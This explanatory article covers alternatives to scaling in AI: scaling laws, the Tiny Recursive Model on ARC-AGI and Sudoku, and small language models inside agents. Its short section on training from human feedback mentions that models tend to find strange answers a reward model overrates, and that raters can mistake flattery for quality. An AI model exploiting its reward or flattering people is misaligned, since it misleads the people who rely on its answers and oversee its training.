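# Alternatives to scale in AI research: smaller specialised models, interpretable design and self-alignment

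## Scaling, and the three kinds of alternative to it

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means improving a model by using more parameters, data or computing power, in training or in use. Much of the progress in AI since the early 2010s has come from scaling, especially in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Three research programmes seek progress by other means. The first builds small models, or models fitted to one kind of task. The second builds models whose inner workings people can understand. The third works on alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and what people want, and tries to have models do most of the aligning themselves or to keep them in line with human values as those values change.

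A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that computation. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion parameters. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore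 takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Loss measures prediction error. For each prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39, and certainty gives zero. Researchers average the loss over text the model was not trained on.

### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a smooth curve. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, it followed

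L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Parameters and data have similar laws of their own, and doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since they could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 with little effect. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), another textbook, puts the law's influence down to its range. Because it holds over many orders of magnitude, a laboratory can predict from cheap models how a very expensive one will turn out.

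But the exponent is tiny. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) restates the law in terms of accuracy, defined as 1/L. Accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.05, so compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3. By the formula, each step would have lowered the loss by only about a fifth.

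How bad this is depends on the yardstick. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20, which sounds a good deal better than "twice as accurate". There is also a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected their curve to level off. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form that researchers now use most:

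L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the minimum loss, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and data grow. The loss above E falls by a larger percentage than the total loss does.

Researchers also corrected the early advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 and found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 and other large models of its time had too little training text for their size.

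A small fall in loss can still bring a large gain in ability, for example on tasks with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot repair a mistake, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows 69 steps and 99.9% allows 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a test of single questions, therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long. Real models do worse than this formula predicts, because they make more mistakes once their context contains their own earlier ones.

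Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues in which certain abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a threshold. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that other researchers call such jumps a mirage created by all-or-nothing scoring. Nobody can predict from the loss curve which ability will appear when. In earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, as few as 39% of the tasks examined improved predictably with scale.

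### Training, thinking time and numbers of agents

Developers can use computing power not only to train a model but also to let it compute for longer on each answer, usually by having it write out its reasoning first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which the model looks up words in a list that gives each a number, and keeps a running total. Without written reasoning, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in one go, while R1, the version of it that reasons before answering, managed more than 100.

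Developers can also scale the number of agents, meaning copies of a model that act on their own over many steps. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof, running on a model that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The project used all three kinds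 of scale, but the scaling law above describes only training.

### The case for scale

The classic statement of the case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton saw one pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps for a while, but progress then stalls and a general method that can use more computation overtakes them. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced programs built on facts about phonemes and the vocal tract, and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit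 from computation without limit.

The Navier–Stokes result fits the pattern well. OpenAI succeeded by running a very capable general system on a huge scale, and it set the same model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Anyone who argues in 2026 that scaling no longer produces gains has to explain results of this kind.

Still, Sutton's lesson is about methods that make good use of computation, not about parameter counts, so it is compatible with a small network that goes over a problem many times before it answers. The essay is a stronger objection to interpretable design, because Sutton warns specifically against building human ideas of how thought works into a machine.

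### The critics

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, accept that scale is useful but object to how much of the field's attention it takes. Their first complaint is that the science behind it is weak. On benchmarks for medical images, object detection and text, performance levels off beyond a certain size, and models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do. Test questions also leak into training data, which inflates the largest models' scores. Many useful problems don't need a large model. In one study of seizure outcomes in epilepsy, logistic regression (a statistical method far older than deep learning) predicted as well as a deep network. On tables of business data, methods based on decision trees beat neural networks and ran much faster.

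Varoquaux and colleagues also dispute Sutton's economics. Sutton credited the falling price of computation, but they point to rising spending, since the size of large models was doubling every five months while the price of a gigabyte of memory had barely moved in a decade. Running the models also costs money and uses energy. A general-purpose model uses more electricity per query than a model trained for the specific task, and within a few weeks of public release, a popular chatbot has used more energy than its training did. Finally, they object that scale concentrates power, because if good research needs hardware that only a few companies own, those companies decide which questions the field asks.

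The criticism of weak science holds up best for narrow tasks with a clear measure of success. It is weaker for open-ended work, where most of the paper's evidence comes from 2022 to 2024 benchmarks that later models have far surpassed. Even for tabular data, the evidence is changing. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that neural networks for such data keep improving as compute grows, including on real data sets, although steady improvement alone does not mean they outperform decision trees. Better models do not resolve the concerns about cost and concentration, which do not depend on benchmarks.

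The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between compute and performance is breaking down and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones, according to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker had already used the same pairs in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She also cited two years of entries to a public leaderboard, where more and more models above 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. She attributed these results to better data and better training techniques, including distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

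These comparisons are a flawed test of whether size matters because they set new small models against old large ones. BLOOM dates from 2022 and Aya 23 from 2024, and Falcon 180B came out in 2023, some months before Llama-3 8B. Training methods improved in between, and many early large models were trained on too little text. So the pairs show that better training can make up for a twentyfold difference in size. Testing whether size still helps when training stays the same requires models from the same generation.

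Sinha and colleagues ran such a test on two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Qwen3 models ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters and the Gemma3 models from 4 to 27 billion. On the running-total task, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect at the first step. The larger models still stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. But without written reasoning, even the best model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

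Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer a reason why size helps. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on the same text, mixed with new tasks, some common and some rare. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Simpler experiments suggested the mechanism. A small network briefly learns from an example of a rare task, but training on the common tasks overwrites what it learned before the next example arrives. A large network has spare capacity, so it retains what it learns from each example and builds on it.

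Hooker is therefore right that parameter counts are a poor guide to ability across generations, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that size no longer matters. Part of the progress in small models may even come from large ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen mostly because of distillation from better and better frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel reports that some coding agents that run on consumer hardware have caught up with last year's frontier models. Small models that catch up in this way may be drawing on this year's frontier models.

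### Three alternatives with separate goals

The three programmes address different problems, though they are easy to confuse because each departs from building larger versions of the same model. A network with seven million parameters is small enough for a laptop, but it is still hard to interpret because its parameters are unlabelled numbers. An interpretable model may pursue goals that people dislike, and a self-aligned model can be as large and opaque as any other.

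**Smaller and specialised models** could reduce costs, energy use and dependence on the few companies with the largest data centres. A small language model is one that runs at usable speed on a consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. A specialised model has an architecture or training data fitted to one kind of task, and it need not be small. Experiments by Huang and colleagues give some reason to expect specialisation to work, because the small networks in their simpler experiments could represent each task on its own and failed only when tasks competed for space. Research on small models takes little compute but is easy to get wrong. Lourie and colleagues found scaling laws in models of just four million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Their fit was accurate when they tried 256 training settings per model size, but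 unreliable with 16. Beating a carelessly tuned rival is therefore weak evidence for a new small design.

**Interpretability by design** means building a model so that parts people can understand carry its actual computation, with the aim of letting people check and correct its reasoning. In the more common approach, post-hoc interpretability, researchers train a model for performance alone and then study it with separate tools, such as a simple classifier that detects from the network's internal activity whether a sentence is about medicine. Such a classifier can mislead researchers about how the network works, because the activity may carry information about medicine that the network never uses. One way to build in interpretability is a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes every prediction pass through units tied to named concepts. If a unit really stands for "medicine", turning it down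 should change the answer in the way its name suggests, and researchers can test that directly. The constraint may reduce performance, and a label may describe its unit poorly.

**Self-alignment and dynamic value alignment** start from the shortcomings of ordinary training from human feedback. That training begins with a base model, which has only learned to predict text and may well continue a question with more questions. People write examples of good answers, and the model trains on those. Next it produces several answers to the same request, and human raters choose the one they prefer. From these choices a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

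1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores, so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point, because otherwise the model tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

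Aligning a model with human feedback takes a great deal of labour, and raters can mistake confidence or flattery for quality. Self-alignment replaces most of this work with data or judgements that the model itself produces, often guided by a short list of written principles. It could be cheap and keep working where people can no longer judge the answers well, but the model may train on its own errors. Dynamic value alignment addresses a different weakness, which is that a reward model keeps rewarding what particular people preferred at a particular time, even after they have changed their minds. These methods try to update the model as values change, so someone has to decide whose changes count and how quickly the model should follow them.

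## The Tiny Recursive Model: solving puzzles with seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a neural network that solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published it in October 2025. It has about seven million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the language model DeepSeek R1, and makes up for its small size by going over each puzzle many times. It became well known because it beat several large language models on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI.

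### The puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it could not have prepared for. In the format described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. A rule might be to fill each enclosed shape with yellow. The solver then receives a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the matching output, with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and no two tasks share a rule.

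Two people who tried the private tasks of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has more complex rules. At least two untrained members of the public solved each of its tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, publishes some tasks and withholds others to check whether a system does well only on puzzles its developers have seen.

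### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

TRM simplifies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two small networks with 27 million parameters in total. The fast network was meant to work out details and the slow one to plan, a design inspired by how parts of the brain operate at different speeds. Each network updates a hidden state, a list of numbers for every cell of the grid. In each round, the fast network runs twice and the slow network once, and then they do the same again. The model then converts the slow network's state into an answer. The next round starts from both networks' current states, and there can be up to 16 rounds.

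HRM's reported score on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks was 41%. In ARC Prize's own test, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it scored 32% on withheld ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The testers also replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer (the network design behind most language models) of the same size, which scored within about five points of the original. The number of rounds mattered far more. A second round added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from using many rounds in training. A model trained that way scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

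### How the loop works

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the rounds and dropped the hierarchy. TRM has one network with two layers and works with three quantities: the question x, the current answer y and a hidden state z, which serves as working notes. Each consists of a vector of 512 numbers per cell. Training runs as follows:

```
for each training puzzle (x, correct_answer):
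    y, z = starting values
    repeat up to 16 times:             # rounds
        repeat 3 times:                # learning uses only the third pass
            repeat 6 times:
                z = net(x, y, z)       # update the notes
            y = net(y, z)              # update the answer
        compare y with correct_answer and adjust net
        stop early if net predicts that y is correct
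```

The same network updates both z and y. Its input includes x when the task is to update z and omits x when the task is to update y, which is how the network distinguishes the two. One round takes 21 runs of the network, so 16 rounds take 336 runs and pass through 672 layers. After training, the model always completes all 16 rounds.

After every round, the training program compares the current answer with the correct one, adjusts the parameters, and passes y and z to the next round as a fresh starting point. The network therefore learns to improve whatever half-finished answer it receives, and the computer never has to keep all 336 runs in memory at once.

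Jolicoeur-Martineau tested most of these choices on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus. HRM had passed the training signal back through only the last two of its six network runs per round, on the assumption that the hidden states had settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that they had not, and passing the signal back through a full pass of seven runs raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Accuracy was lower with separate networks for y and z (82.4%), with a four-layer network and fewer repetitions (79.5%), and with y and z merged into a single state (71.9%). Bigger networks did worse because they overfitted, learning the few training puzzles too closely.

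### Results and cost

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reports it. On ARC-AGI, each model had two attempts per puzzle. "Direct prediction" is a network that answers in one go. Attention lets each position in a transformer draw on all the others. One version of TRM replaces it with a simpler, fixed way of mixing cells.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
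|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 27M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5M (Sudoku), 19M (others) | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7T | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

So the best figures for Sudoku and for ARC-AGI come from different versions of the model. The version that solves 87.4% of Sudokus solves none of the mazes. TRM beat most of the language models listed in the paper, but Grok 4 scored well above it on both sets of ARC-AGI puzzles.

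TRM was trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and tested on 423,000 new ones. The training data also included 1,000 reshuffled copies of each puzzle, made through changes that keep it valid, such as swapping digits. For ARC-AGI, the training program made 1,000 variants of each task by rotating, reflecting, shifting and recolouring the grids. The Sudoku runs took less than 36 hours on one L40S, a mid-range data-centre chip. The ARC-AGI runs took about three days on four of the more powerful H100s, or about 290 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the ARC-AGI runs would cost about $600 to $900, which most university groups could afford.

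### What the ARC-AGI score rests on

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analysed a trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had released. They ran it on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and counted only its top answer.

In the official procedure, TRM attempts 1,000 rotated and recoloured variants of each test puzzle, a program reverses those changes, and the most common answer is chosen by vote. This scored 40.00%, while a single pass over the original puzzle scored 29.25%. More than a quarter of the score therefore came from voting, which means that TRM's answer to a puzzle often changed when only the colours or the orientation did. A solver that had fully grasped the rule would not be affected by such changes. Still, 29.25% is a good result for a single pass of so small a network, and more than HRM's one-pass competitor achieved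 with two attempts.

Next they changed the puzzle's identifier, a label that comes with every input and selects a learned vector of 512 numbers. With a blank or random identifier, accuracy fell from 40.00% to zero. The drop results from how the model receives a task, so it doesn't prove memorisation. Unlike a person or a language model, TRM never gets the example pairs and the test grid together. ARC Prize explains, for HRM, that the input consists of one grid and an identifier. The example pairs of the evaluation tasks are part of the training data, and the network has to learn during training which rule belongs to which identifier. Without the right identifier, it has no information about which rule to apply, like a person shown the test grid without the examples.

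The result shows that TRM cannot attempt a new ARC-AGI puzzle without further training on that puzzle's examples. It does not show that TRM memorised answers, since the correct outputs for the test grids were never in the training data. ARC Prize found that most of HRM's performance came from training on the examples from the evaluation tasks. HRM scored 31% when trained on those alone, compared with 41% when trained on the full set. CompressARC, another small system that Chollet and colleagues describe, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone. This takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, and the system solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

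The figure of seven million parameters also leaves out the vectors that the model learns for the identifiers. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, gives the size as seven million "plus task embeddings", which are these vectors. Each variant of each task has its own vector. With 960 training tasks and 1,000 variants of each, the vectors contain up to 490 million learned numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself. Only one vector is used at a time, so together they are more like a large lookup table than a large network, but they may store much of what TRM learns about individual puzzles. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest this too, though they did not examine the model's internals to check.

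Finally, they read out the answer after each recursion step. Accuracy was 38.25% after the first step and 40.50% after the fourth, and further steps did not change it. On these puzzles, TRM reaches nearly all of its correct answers in the first step, and the repetition seems to matter mainly for training the network, as it did in HRM.

These findings come from one trained copy of TRM and one benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. On that benchmark, TRM is better described as fitted to the puzzles, although finding a rule from three examples by training on them is an achievement in its own right. Sudoku is different because all Sudokus share the same rules and TRM needs no separate identifier for each. TRM solved hundreds of thousands of Sudokus that it had never seen.

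### Where repetition helps

Later work confirms that the loop matters much more for some puzzles than for others. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares the looping models with a transformer that makes a single pass. On ARC-AGI-1, with one attempt, the single-pass model solved 30.75%, HRM 32% and TRM 40%. The single-pass model solved 18.3% of Sudoku puzzles and 8% of mazes, while TRM solved 87.4% and 80%. The paper describes HRM and TRM as retrained, but several of their scores match Jolicoeur-Martineau's to the decimal and may have been copied. The differences on Sudoku and mazes are too large for this to change the conclusion.

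The single-pass model also needed much less computation to run. Reusing parameters saves TRM memory but not computation, and by the paper's formula 16 rounds require 84 times as much computation as one pass of the single-pass model. On ARC-AGI, voting multiplies this by 1,000.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned a procedure that works on harder cases. Their arithmetic puzzles give the numbers and result of a calculation, and the model must fill in the missing operators. All training examples had results up to 101. TRM solved 98.8% of new puzzles in that range, but only 36.2% of those with results between 102 and 201. Part of its skill is therefore tied to the training range, even where it does more than recall training puzzles. The researchers' own 13.6-million-parameter model, which limits how far the hidden state can move in one update, solved 71.2% of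 the puzzles outside that range. It also solved 98.4% of Sudokus and, with two attempts per task, 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1. The researchers found no general benefit from separate fast and slow networks or from making the repeated block larger.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, merged y and z into a single state after all. Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried this and lost 15 points. Their version, STRM, blends each new output of the network into the state s instead of replacing it:

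s ← (1 − a) · s + a · net(s + x)

The rate a differs across the 512 numbers in each vector. Numbers with a = 1 are overwritten every time, while those with the slowest setting, a = 1/49, change only gradually. The model reads its answer from the slower half alone, so the faster half can serve as scratch space. With the same number of parameters and the same computation, STRM solved at most 92.1% of Sudokus and TRM at most 88.3%. Late in training, TRM's accuracy on new puzzles fell to 77.3%, while STRM's stayed above 90%. On ARC-AGI, STRM solved 50.0% of the first version and 8.3% of the second, which is 5.4 and 0.5 percentage points above TRM's published scores.

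STRM's Sudoku results also show the step-by-step improvement that Roye-Azar and colleagues did not find on ARC-AGI. Without further training, accuracy rose from 85.1% with 8 rounds to 91.2% with 16 and 96.7% with 64.

Glass and colleagues also found an error in TRM's maze data. A maze can have several shortest paths, and rotating a solved maze could yield a different path from the one the test counted as correct. Once they fixed this, plain TRM reached 94.5% on Maze-Hard, well above the published 85.3%.

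### From grids to text

TRM fills in a whole grid at once and then revises it, whereas a language model produces one token at a time, using only the text so far. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, adapted TRM to this setting by running its loop before each new character. They trained it to copy, reverse and add short strings, and compared it with an ordinary transformer that used the same amount of computation. The transformer got every character right when copying and reversing, and 80% right when adding. The adapted TRM got 11%, 10% and 12%, close to guessing.

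The nested loop seems to be the problem, because a simpler design that kept two states but updated them without an inner loop learned addition fairly well. Rauba and colleagues suspect that the training signal barely reaches the early steps of the inner loop. Their version also had to reset y and z every time the network was called, because otherwise information could leak between different stretches of text. This stopped the model from carrying y and z from one round to the next, which had been the most useful part of HRM. The experiment used very small models and strings of ten characters. Its results are discouraging for applying TRM directly to text, but they are weaker evidence about other ways of letting a language model repeat its computation.

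### What the hidden states contain

A language model that reasons in writing produces text that people can read, though the text may not describe its reasoning faithfully. TRM's intermediate steps are vectors. The model can convert y into a grid after every round, so an observer can watch the answer change, but it has no way to convert z into something readable.

Most of the work on reading these states concerns HRM. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, erased, froze and swapped its two states as it solved puzzles. On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Erasing it at the first round lowered per-cell accuracy by 7 percentage points, and erasing it at the last round lowered it by 26. When they replaced it with the state from another puzzle, the model began to overwrite the given digits with the other puzzle's. These results agree with Jolicoeur-Martineau's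 interpretation of the slow state as the current answer. In mazes, however, the fast state held the route for most of the process, so the two states have no fixed roles.

Rodrigues and Kang then used simple classifiers on the hidden states, which could tell with about 90% accuracy whether a row of the Sudoku broke the rules or whether a path connected start and goal. But when they removed the directions in the state that the classifiers relied on, the model's performance fell no more than when they removed random ones. The hidden states contained the information, but there was no evidence that the model used it in that form. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. Deleting the 50 features ranked most important did no more damage than deleting 50 at random.

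### Frontier models on the same puzzles

TRM's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 was a strong score for October 2025, and the paper won first prize for papers in that year's ARC Prize contest. Other systems soon overtook TRM. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning entry in the contest itself solved 24% at $0.20 per task, using a pretrained model trained further on each puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% at $0.81 per task, and 54% at $31 when an added program had it check and refine its answers.

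By late 2026 the benchmark was close to solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in that year's contest passed 85% on the private tasks and the best reached 91.25%, all with open-source systems that run offline. The direct descendants of TRM score far lower. STRM solves 8.3% of ARC-AGI-2, and the model by Shakhvalieva and colleagues solves 11.7%.

TRM is also not clearly cheaper than frontier models on these puzzles. It has to train on the examples from every task it solves, so the cost of its answers includes training. ARC Prize paid $1.68 per task to train and run HRM on ARC-AGI-2, for a score of 2%. The estimate of $600 to $900 for TRM, spread over the 120 public evaluation tasks, comes to $5 to $7.50 each. A frontier model costs far more to train, but its developer pays that once for all its uses.

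The foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small interactive worlds without giving it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, in a run that cost $26,000. TRM learns only from worked examples, so there is no obvious way to apply it to this benchmark.

The model works best on puzzles with fixed rules and answers that a program can check, where one cheap training run produces a network that can be used on any number of new cases. Even then, each kind of puzzle needs its own network. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a single model on four kinds at once, it solved 28% of the arithmetic puzzles and none of the Sudokus or mazes, although they stopped that run early. They propose using such networks as tools that a language model can call for problems of the right kind.

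## Small language models inside AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks such as fixing a bug or checking a company's payroll records, and most of them send every step to one large general-purpose model. In June 2025, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at the AI chipmaker NVIDIA argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that this is wasteful. They proposed using small models for most steps and large ones only where a task needs them. Unlike the Tiny Recursive Model, the small models are ordinary language models that work with text, so developers can put them into existing agents.

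### What an agent does between request and result

A language model can only read inputs and write text. To turn it into an agent, developers build a harness, a program that gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as web search or a calendar. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short text in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. The model chooses every step in some agents, while in others ordinary code sets the order and calls a model for particular jobs.

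*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) studies the model calls in Wactorz, an open-source home automation agent. When a user types "turn off the TV", the first call only sorts the request into one of four categories, with a one-word answer. The next call lists all the devices in the building, and the model returns the command for the right one. If the user asks about existing devices or automations instead, the model picks one of ten labels. The agent plans and writes code only when the user wants something lasting, such as a light that turns on whenever a door opens. One call then plans the components, and others write the Python code for them.

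The agent makes the sorting call for every message, and the answer is always one of the same four words. Belcak and colleagues believe that most calls in most agents are similarly narrow and repetitive.

### The case for small models

Belcak and colleagues claim that small models are powerful enough for most of the calls an AI agent makes to a language model, suit those calls better than large models do, and cost less.

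*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* cites published benchmark scores to argue that small models are powerful enough for agents. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models in commonsense reasoning and code generation while running about 15 times as fast. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. Some of the comparisons set a new small model against an older large one, a weakness they share with Hooker's examples. The researchers did not test a small model in place of a large one in a working agent. In a talk published by Arize, *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak called the work a position piece that collects observations and evidence.

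The claim that small models suit agents rests on how agents use a model. Long prompts confine a general-purpose model to a small part of what it can do. The code that reads the answers also needs an exact format, and a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on that one format should make fewer errors. NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI* says that such a model won't drift from the format because "it isn't aware of any other output formats". That is too strong, since fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on text in every common format.

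Without fine-tuning, small models differ widely in how reliably they call tools. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports that on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 76.6% of tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B failed, compared with 15.7% for Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters. The weakest models failed mostly because the harness could not read their calls. Qwen3-14B, at 18.6%, did no better than Qwen3-4B, so training seems to matter more than size here.

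Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes a few hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and a company can keep it on its own machines. But a cheaper model may need more calls to finish the same task. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash read far more tokens than the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro because it explored more before reaching a result.

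### Replacing the large model

Belcak and colleagues set out a procedure for converting an existing agent:

1. Log the agent's calls to the large model, apart from those that talk to the user, with prompts, answers and tool calls.
2. After collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove personal and confidential data.
3. Group similar calls with a clustering algorithm to find recurring jobs, such as summarising one type of document.
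4. Choose a small model for each job, based on its abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune it on the examples of that job. A common method, LoRA, trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest alone.
6. Repeat as new data comes in, and retrain the router, the component that decides which model gets which call.

The fifth step includes distillation as an option, but fine-tuning on the logged answers is already distillation, because those answers come from the large model. The small model will also learn the large model's mistakes unless developers filter them out, for example by keeping only calls from successful tasks.

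The researchers then estimate how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents. Their figures are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a model in each role, 40% for Open Operator, which automates office workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through screenshots and simulated clicks. They based these figures on their own judgement, listing what each agent uses a language model for and considering which uses were routine. They did not count calls or replace any with calls to a small model, so the estimates are untested predictions.

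### What the replacement saves

Suppose a small model costs a twentieth as much per call as the large one and takes over 60% of the calls. With the original bill set at 1, the new bill is

0.40 + 0.60 × 1/20 = 0.43

or 43% of the old one. The calls that stay with the large model make up nearly all of it, so even a free small model would only bring the bill down to 40%. If a tenth of the small model's calls fail and the large model redoes them, that adds 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the bill comes to 49%.

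Such failures are cheap because the system notices them. An error that nobody notices may end in a wrong payment or a faulty report, and putting that right can cost far more than a model call. Let u be the share of the small model's calls that go wrong unnoticed, over and above the large model's own rate, and let H be the average cost of such an error, measured in large-model calls. The remaining saving of 51% is gone when

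0.60 × u × H = 0.51, or u × H = 0.85

With one unnoticed error in every 100 calls, the saving disappears at H = 85, when the average error costs as much as 85 large-model calls. Kasnesis and colleagues paid an average of 4.3 cents per call for Claude Sonnet 5, a large model from Anthropic. At that price, 85 calls cost about $3.70, the same as roughly seven minutes of work at $30 an hour.

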